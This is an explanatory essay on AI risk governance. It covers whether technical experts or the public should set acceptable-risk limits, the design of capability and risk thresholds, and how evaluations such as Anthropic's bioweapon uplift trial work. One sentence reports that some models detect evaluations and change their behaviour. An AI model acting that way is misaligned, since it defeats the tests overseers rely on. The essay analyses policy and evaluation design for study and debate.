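# Technical Expertise and Public Voice in the Governance of AI Risk

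## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI risk governance is the body of laws, company rules and public institutions that determine how much danger from AI systems is acceptable and what developers must do about it. Since 2023, much of it has come to rely on tests of individual models. A developer measures what a new model can do and, if the model reaches a limit set beforehand, adds safeguards or holds it back. The main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths from a biological attack or loss of human control over AI systems. Critics argue that this approach gives engineers and researchers close to the AI companies a standing that workers, users and affected communities lack. Defenders reply that judging catastrophic risk requires specialist knowledge.

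### Frontier AI, evaluations and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, so what the term covers changes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, without a fixed model size or amount of training compute, and counts the tools and permissions a model has in use toward whether it is at the frontier. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add further safeguards. Companies publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, documents that link evaluation results to safeguards and to decisions about training or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these links "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a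 certain level, a certain response follows.

The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes a path from an AI model's capability to a harm. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

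OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In early August, a few days of internal evaluations showed large gains. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company concluded overnight, based on those results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this on 7 August, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of every use in which the model acted as an agent. It planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity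 functions to a group of testers first. On 3 September it released the model, which by then it had judged to be Critical, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

Few people are equipped to answer the factual question of whether Astra can break into a hardened system unaided. Whether the public should accept a widely available model of that kind, given protections of a certain strength, depends both on the facts and on how much risk a hospital or a power company should bear for benefits that go largely to others. OpenAI answered both questions. In August it promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model, and it spoke of working with civil society on responsible deployment. It described no role for the public in setting the threshold, which represents a judgement about how likely and how severe a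 harm may be.

### Epistemic and political authority

A person has epistemic authority on a question when others have reason to believe that person's judgement. Political authority is the right to make decisions that bind others. *Democratic Authority*, by the philosopher David Estlund (2007), gives the best-known account of why epistemic authority does not confer political authority. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He calls the inference from knowing what should be done to having a right to order it the "expert/boss fallacy". A patient has good reason to believe a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can provide it.

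Estlund's argument holds even if the experts are right. Suppose that one religion is true and its followers know what the law should be. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could rule over everyone who mistakenly doubts them, which few people accept. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that economists' knowledge gives them no better claim to rule. He holds that such a claim would need to rest on expertise that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, even a mistaken one, and he conjectures that no ranking of political knowers above everyone else would meet this requirement. One reason for doubt is that a highly educated group may share other traits that narrow its moral vision, and citizens can reasonably worry about this even where it turns out to be false.

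In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", when it is true, is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He added that majorities boss people too. Estlund granted this in *On Bosses* (2006) and said that some bosses are legitimate, but he rejects superior knowledge as the justification. *Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If common assumptions about politics in a divided society hold, citizens normally have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or else different citizens have reason to obey different experts. Other philosophers defend expert rule more fully than Caplan did in that exchange.

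Knowledge still matters. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. The verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because a trial is a decent way of finding the truth. Nobody would feel bound by a coin toss, though it would be just as fair to both sides.

Specialists can also inform a decision without making it. The International AI Safety Report gathers scientific evidence for governments and, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes, makes no specific policy recommendations. In the Astra case, by contrast, OpenAI both interpreted the tests and chose the response.

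### The critics' argument

Critics seldom lay out their case step by step. Pieced together from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. Governance treats as risk what model tests can show.
2. Few people can design those tests or read their results.
3. Those people work at the AI companies or come from circles near them.
4. Their findings steer binding decisions.
5. Everyone else loses influence over which harms count and how much risk society takes.

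The evidence for these premises is uneven. Official texts support the first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one company ranked risks partly by how feasible they were to measure and monitor, and left out chemical and nuclear threats without a detailed explanation. Harms that appear slowly, in workplaces or in loan decisions, are easily left out under such a rule. However, METR lists illegal discrimination among the harms that Cohere and NVIDIA cover.

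Few people dispute that only a small number of people can design or interpret the tests, and specialists base their own case on this. The claim that those people come from or near the companies needs qualifying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, and only 4.0% of those with a recorded affiliation worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 44.9% at universities. Experts on AI risk in general are therefore mostly not company staff. But the panel covered many kinds of risk, and the people who run tests for dangerous capabilities are a much smaller group. It is also hard to infer experts' funding, training or former employers from their affiliations. The panel was geographically narrow too, since about 79% of the experts whose region the study recorded were in North America or Europe.

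Findings steer binding decisions more than they did when the first frameworks appeared as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can then hold each company to the thresholds it set. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. However, releasing a model exposes people to a risk they did not choose without commanding them to do anything, so it is not an exercise of authority in Estlund's sense. Critics therefore need the further claim that imposing a risk on others requires justification much as commanding them does, which many people will find plausible.

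The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave only the measuring to specialists, in which case the public would lose little. The public loses more when the specialists also decide, perhaps without noticing, what is worth measuring and how much danger is tolerable. Most of the dispute is about how often that happens.

This argument leads to two claims that need different evidence. The injustice claim is that people who bear the consequences of AI have no say in decisions about it, which is wrong even when the decisions are good. The knowledge claim is that the decisions are worse because decision-makers lack what those people know. A company could address the knowledge claim by interviewing nurses or warehouse workers and using what it learned, without giving them any power. Giving them a vote would partly address the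 injustice claim, even if they had nothing new to report.

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two professors at the University of Edinburgh, made both complaints shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They accept that government needs a great deal of technical AI expertise. Their historical cases concern knowledge. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. These cases are evidence against relying on narrow expertise, but weaker evidence that lay people should decide, since a specialist in human physiology might have caught either mistake. To support the injustice claim, Vallor and Luger raise questions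 that engineering training can't answer, such as which experts can judge what makes a harm "significant" to you. A more recent version of the argument, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), goes beyond consultation, proposing paid community steering bodies and the use of contracts or regulation to secure affected groups' authority over evaluation priorities and deployment thresholds.

Technical AI safety research also offers a mathematical argument for inclusion. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report how the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Mennell presented it at Stanford in November 2023. The argument concerns an agent who cares about several independent features of the world but can only give an optimising system a goal that covers some of them. Hadfield-Mennell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, the system will eventually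 produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards, because it increases the listed features by reducing the unlisted ones. If each feature is the concern of a different person, anyone whose concern the goal omits ends up worse off, rather than just missing a share of the benefits. Members of the audience objected that real features are often linked, and that the result may fail when they are. The theorem also supports the injustice claim only indirectly, because it concerns what a system optimises, and a developer could include everyone's interests in the goal without letting any of them decide.

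### Origins in 2023

The argument took its present form while Britain was preparing the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In July of that year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published an editorial in *Science* titled *AI safety on whose terms?* The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the institutions and people around it. Their title raises the question of who decides, but their thesis is more about knowledge. They argue that a purely technical field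 cannot answer the important questions about danger.

The best-known public protest came on 30 October, two days before the summit, in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals. Three British bodies coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. The American union federation AFL-CIO and the European and international trade union confederations signed, as did Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event that focused too much on remote "existential risks" from systems built by "the very same corporations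 who now seek to shape the rules". They listed harms already occurring, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan profiling and discredited predictive policing.

The signatories wanted "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", but did not specify which decisions an equal seat would cover. They argued that it would give the public and policymakers the full picture, so their demand for power rested partly on a claim about knowledge. The three coordinators took their case to a separate forum in London on the eve of the summit, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023). Work was not on the summit's formal agenda, as the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) records, although Sunak spoke about it in his closing remarks. The union confederations represent tens of millions of workers. Their signatures are good evidence of what organised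 labour objected to, but weaker evidence of how those workers would weigh a present harm against a possible catastrophe.

Chen (2023), policy director of the American research institute Data & Society, raised a different worry in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, that the phrase would narrow the debate even if everyone could take part. Chen drew a parallel with the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, reform then turned towards modernising the police and away from challenging state violence. AI activists might likewise end up arguing over audits and evaluations while surveillance continued and workers kept losing power. A year after the *Science* editorial, Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) criticised talk of safety as "a purely technical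 process" and put Lazar and Nelson first on its reading list. In one of its own briefs on that list, the institute urges governments to hire people trained in the humanities and social sciences, which would broaden the range of experts but could leave the public with no more say than before.

### "AI safety" as a contested term

Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls it a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to cooperate around it while each defines it differently. Safety in the White House Blueprint included protection from discrimination and bias, while in California's Senate Bill 1047 (2024) it mainly meant preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage, so a model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's.

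In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries help determine whom outsiders see as its experts and invite into political discussion. They propose that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. This definition includes work on bias and privacy as well as work on catastrophe. The researcher Shazeda Ahmed, whose talk Valenzuela and Harding summarise, describes AI safety as a community with its own vocabulary and founding texts. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the AI safety community's main forums accepts contributions only from people whom the moderators consider experts.

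Others want to keep the term narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and should have different names. Albergotti agreed, adding that a workplace safety regulator would do its job worse if it also had to handle discrimination and carbon emissions. Nelson answered that the term had been broad from the start and that the British government had narrowed it. Neither definition determines who should decide, since a government could count biased lending as a safety problem and still leave it entirely to specialists in bias.

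The specialist reply is that citizens cannot learn from discussion whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Someone has to test it, and the tests are getting harder to interpret. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so a reassuring score may mean very little to anyone who does not know how the test works. Everyday experience is a poor guide to a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse. Decisions may also have to be made quickly. OpenAI went from its first worrying results to new restrictions within days. Specialists can add that present harms already have advocates and regulators, while rare and extreme ones are easily left off the agenda. A defender of this view can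 accept everything Estlund says about experts and bosses and still hold that a public body puts the lives of those it represents at risk when it overrules the people who understand the tests.

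## How a judgement about acceptable risk becomes a capability threshold

A test result can guide a decision only once someone has set a limit to compare it with. In AI governance, most of these limits are on what a model can do, although their purpose is to keep the danger to people acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how a company or regulator could derive a limit on a model's abilities from an acceptable level of danger. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

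### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The easiest limit to apply is a compute threshold, which is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers can forecast the computation before training starts, so a regulator can apply this limit early. But a model that took a lot of computation to train may be harmless, and better methods let developers build more capable models with less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer study.

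A capability threshold, such as the Critical level that OpenAI's Astra reached, is a better guide to danger. It is still indirect, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a regulator might rule that releasing a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that does a certain amount of economic damage.

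Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In mid-2024, no AI company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

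### From acceptable risk to safeguards

In the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, the limits follow from one another.

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Specialists build a threat model, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk model.
3. They estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This level becomes the capability threshold.
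4. They choose safeguards that would bring the risk from a more capable model back under the limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Specialists estimate that a model able to guide a novice through acquiring a pathogen would add 1 in 10,000 if anyone could use it freely, and that access controls would cut that added risk by 90%. The ability to guide a novice becomes the capability threshold, and access controls become the required safeguard because they bring the added risk down to the regulator's limit. If the regulator had instead allowed 1 in 10,000, the model would have needed no controls, even with the same estimates.

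Most of the work in the middle of this procedure requires specialists. But nobody can list every way a general-purpose technology could cause harm, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Whoever picks them has a good deal of influence, because a harm that nobody has modelled cannot trigger a safeguard, however cautious the regulator is.

The companies' early frameworks largely skipped the first step. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because attackers may be unable to access the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

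Even so, the three researchers recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so poor. There have been few incidents, so the estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are both weak on rare, extreme events and on dangers that nobody has thought of. Scientists do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence on potential attackers and society's weak points. Evaluations of a model's abilities have problems too, but Koessler and colleagues consider the results much less uncertain than risk estimates.

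A strict risk limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. The estimates are so uncertain that a company could reach the figure it wanted and still look rigorous. Regulators could check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have separate people estimate each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the total.

The case for setting risk thresholds anyway is that they put different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without determining it, and to play a larger part if the estimates improve.

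### What a risk threshold takes for granted

Before choosing a level of acceptable risk, someone has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but exclude harm to workers whom AI systems displace. They offer this limit as an example, for the practical reason that AI contributes marginally to a vast number of events. Still, this limit would remove one of the trade unions' main concerns before anyone had estimated a probability.

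The period over which harm is counted also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months fits the business calendar but could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Choosing a baseline is even harder, because if companies count only the danger their models add to what competitors' future models will cause anyway, each can use the recklessness it expects from the others to justify its own.

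Choosing the level then involves three trade-offs, each of them partly a question of values.

- **Harms against benefits.** Maritime regulators worked out how much economic benefit aviation produces per death and applied the same ratio to shipping, using company revenue to measure the benefit. This would work badly for AI, where a scientific advance might be worth far more to society than it earns for the developer.
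- **Risk against the cost of reducing it.** A regulator can set a looser limit where safeguards are expensive. It can also fix a limit that applies whatever the cost and use the ALARP standard below it.
- **False alarms against missed dangers.** If the estimates may be wrong, a strict limit will sometimes block a safe model and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety where the harm would be severe and irreversible.

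Regulators have made these choices very differently. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues compared limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but engineering alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

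Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Regulators also have better incentives than companies, which gain from releasing a model while other people bear much of the danger. Legitimacy here is a matter of political authority, so a regulator's knowledge alone cannot establish it. Koessler and colleagues say little about where a regulator's mandate should come from, beyond calling for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept and mentioning public consultation as one option.

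### Reading preferences from behaviour, or asking

One way to find out which risks society accepts is to look at what people already do. The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried this in 1969, using accident statistics and estimates of economic benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions behind the method: that national accident records reveal consistent patterns, and that the preferences these records reveal last long enough to support predictions. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

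Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his mathematical relationship. For voluntary activities, the best fit made risk proportional to benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary risks, Starr had only four data points, one of which, natural hazards, had no assigned benefit. Without that point, the best fit was close to a sixth power. Small changes in the assumptions changed the results substantially. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

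A more basic weakness of the method is that people's behaviour reflects much besides their attitude to risk. Americans took to cars as driving became safer, but their incomes were also rising quickly. Otway and Cohen claimed only that the figures could not rule out income as the explanation. People may also accept a danger because they misjudge it. Starr had attached caveats to the results, but others often cited the results without them.

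In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants generally considered existing risks too high, which is a problem for any method that treats existing risks as evidence of what people accept. Their answers showed little systematic link between a technology's current risk and its benefit, but the level of risk they would accept did rise with benefit, as Starr had supposed. The trade-off also depended on qualities that a death count leaves out, such as whether people choose the risk and whether it can kill many at once.

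The original study surveyed members of one civic organisation, who are a poor sample of the public, but the ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed when researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a diverse group of Americans. The original answers are therefore hard to dismiss as a passing mood, although a stable perception can still be mistaken. Neither method gives the public any power over a limit, since researchers interpret the evidence and someone else decides what to do with it.

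### The same risk under different limits

Much can depend on the form of the limit. Suppose, for example, that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills one million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 a year. Spread across about 8.2 billion people, this adds roughly 1 in 80 million to each person's yearly risk of death.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its general approach to such figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as the boundary of what is broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that an activity may normally impose on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society". The model's risk to any one person is about 80 times smaller than 1 in a million, a level at which HSE would not usually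 ask for further action.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident causing 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Multiplying 50 by that frequency gives 0.01. If the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, so that this product stays the same, an event that kills one million people may happen no more than once in 100 million years. The model's risk of 1 in 10,000 is 10,000 times that limit.

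HSE's specialists extended the limit in the same way in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major chemical hazards that HSE has since withdrawn. They were not considering accidents with a million deaths, and HSE warns that its limit may not suit even a burst dam, so the calculation is only an illustration. Other countries' limits fall more than in proportion to the number of deaths. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. If that rule were extended to a million deaths, the model would exceed the limit by a factor of 100 billion.

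| Limit | Maximum yearly probability | The model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in 1 million | About 80 times below |
| HSE, upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | About 8,000 times below |
| HSE, multiple deaths, extended in proportion | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times above |
| Dutch nuclear rule, extended | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 100 billion times above |

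The facts about the model are the same in every row. The limits for individuals cap the danger to each person, so they become easier to meet as the danger spreads over more people. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion because it starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection. The limits on multiple deaths are based on the size of the disaster, regardless of how many people share the risk.

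Weighing costs and benefits gives yet another result. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that price, a safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth £165 million a year. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit, which would raise the figure to £1.65 billion a year. If a company's only effective safeguard cost more than that, the company could argue, on this criterion alone, that it need not adopt the safeguard.

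Someone defending the model's release could say that HSE's limit applies to a single site, whereas a model used worldwide is more like an industry. Ten thousand chemical plants, each exactly at the limit for 50 deaths, would also add up to 100 expected deaths a year. An opponent could reply that a country can recover from one plant accident and learn to prevent the next, while an event that kills a million people might wreck the institutions needed to learn from it. Better evaluations could correct the estimate of 1 in 10,000, but they could not settle whether one enormous loss is worse than the same number of deaths in smaller accidents.

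HSE's limit for multiple deaths has a partly political origin. Specialists estimated the danger that a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed to the surrounding population. Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements to the installations, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that decision.

### Who experts think should set thresholds

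Experts on AI mostly do not want companies to make such decisions alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a study by the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of those invited, 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

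| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, would ideally have regulators define the acceptable level of risk. Panel members would also do more than give advice, because they would share the power to set the threshold. The statement did not specify how a panel would choose its members or settle disagreements, so a respondent could support it while imagining a panel on which companies and academics outnumbered everyone else.

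Asked who should provide input, respondents rated academic and research institutions highest, at 1.43. AI companies scored 1.12, the people most affected by the risks 1.04, and the general public 0.66. Some respondents doubted that the public, or even the people most at risk, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much. That worry is reasonable for steps such as building a risk model, but it has much less force when the question is whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is tolerable.

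The respondents were lukewarm about every suggested basis for a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Starr's approach of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour scored −0.02. They were more confident about the obstacles. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey. They were also nearly as worried about the limitations of model evaluations (1.21) as about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). This casts some doubt on the view that capability thresholds are a much safer choice.

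The sample limits the conclusions we can draw from these figures. Almost a third of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, and only about 125 people answered the questions on who should set thresholds and who should provide input. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

They also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, which drew 45 participants. Anyone could respond, but the organisers advertised it through a blog post, email and LinkedIn. They asked participants for useful publications and for their views on thresholds based on computing power. At least three participants had also taken the expert survey, and participants most often recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds, and eight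 stressed public consultation. The consultation probably reached people who already followed AI policy, and it provides little evidence of what the wider public would accept.

### The charge that technologists set the limits

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which signed the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak, make the critics' case most directly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of deciding without democratic deliberation how much risk society should bear, including the risk to human life. Their main subject is military AI. They argue that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks has become an excuse for abandoning safety standards that engineers developed during the Cold War.

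They rely heavily on Starr, whose later work distinguished measuring risk from accepting it. By their account, Starr held that technologists in a democracy should only quantify the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts also make the decision. The 1969 paper shows how hard that distinction is to maintain in practice, since Starr's choice of how to value electricity helped determine what level of risk the public appeared to have accepted.

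Khlaaf and West also object that company frameworks are vague. Engineers of safety-critical systems work to numerical targets. At the strictest level Khlaaf and West cite, a safety function may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. By contrast, they quote a company's claim that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which comes with no probability or definition of catastrophe.

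OpenAI's handling of Astra supports part of Khlaaf and West's charge, since the company made every main decision itself. Its definition of the Critical level is much more specific than the phrases they criticise. However, the definition describes an ability and does not give the likelihood of harm, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much risk OpenAI was prepared to impose.

The claim that technologists "exclusively" seek to set these limits is too strong. California's elected legislature left the choice of thresholds to the companies and made those choices binding. That gives the arrangement some democratic basis, even if nobody outside the companies approved the level of risk.

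Khlaaf and West also make the older industries sound more democratic than the evidence supports. They write that the United States set its safety limits largely through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. But Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits across several industries and countries and found that most regulators appeared to have copied figures already in use elsewhere. Ministers did decide the Canvey Island case after discussion in Parliament, but HSE later based a general limit for industrial sites on that decision, and the people living near those other sites had played no part in it.

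The word "weakened" in the paper's subtitle raises the separate question of whether the companies' limits are too loose. Khlaaf and West think they are, at least for military uses, while Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, neither side can show that a particular threshold is too loose or too strict.

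## What an evaluation measures and what its designers decide

A company that has set a capability threshold must then determine whether its model has reached it. Evaluators can't safely let a model help someone carry out a biological attack, so they set a less dangerous task and infer the danger from the result. They choose a threat model, a substitute task, a way of drawing out the model's best performance, a comparison group, a scoring method and a pass mark, and then judge how much risk remains. These decisions require technical skill, but they also depend on which errors and harms the evaluators consider worse.

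Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published enough numbers from one such test for outsiders to follow the whole process. The test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic ran it before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described it in the model's system card, a report on testing that developers publish with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial.

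### From a threat to a task

Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. It takes specialists to work out where such people usually fail, but the choice of which weapons to study most closely depends partly on priorities. Anthropic concentrated on biological threats with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no chemical evaluations of its own and drew on analysis by British and American government institutes, while a US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks. Someone more worried about smaller but likelier attacks might have divided the effort differently.

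In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. To carry out such a plan, real attackers would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought people exaggerate how much of a barrier it is. If it is a high barrier, a written exercise overstates the danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a stand-in task can also understate the danger, because attackers may find approaches that the evaluators never tested.

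Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Anthropic gave participants a version of Claude without its safeguards, since refusals would have hidden what the model knew, and let them use its research tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe how much elicitation can change a result. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A success therefore proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Machine learning engineers know how to improve elicitation, but when to stop depends on how capable an attacker the company wants to guard against and how much delay and expense it will accept.

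The control group had only basic internet resources because Anthropic reasoned that the usefulness of AI should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. A statistician can make sure that the two groups are otherwise similar, but other comparisons would have answered different questions. If the control group had used a competitor's chatbot, for example, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller. Anthropic's stated policy was to measure success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, which keeps competitors' newer models out of the baseline.

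### The score and the pass mark

The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps towards a weapon.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Sonnet 4 is a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time as Opus 4. The uplift is the assisted group's score divided by the control group's. All the participants made critical errors, so even a plan with a high score might have failed in practice. Under a rubric that gives partial credit, a nearly complete plan counts as a warning, which makes sense if the attacker might fix the last mistake.

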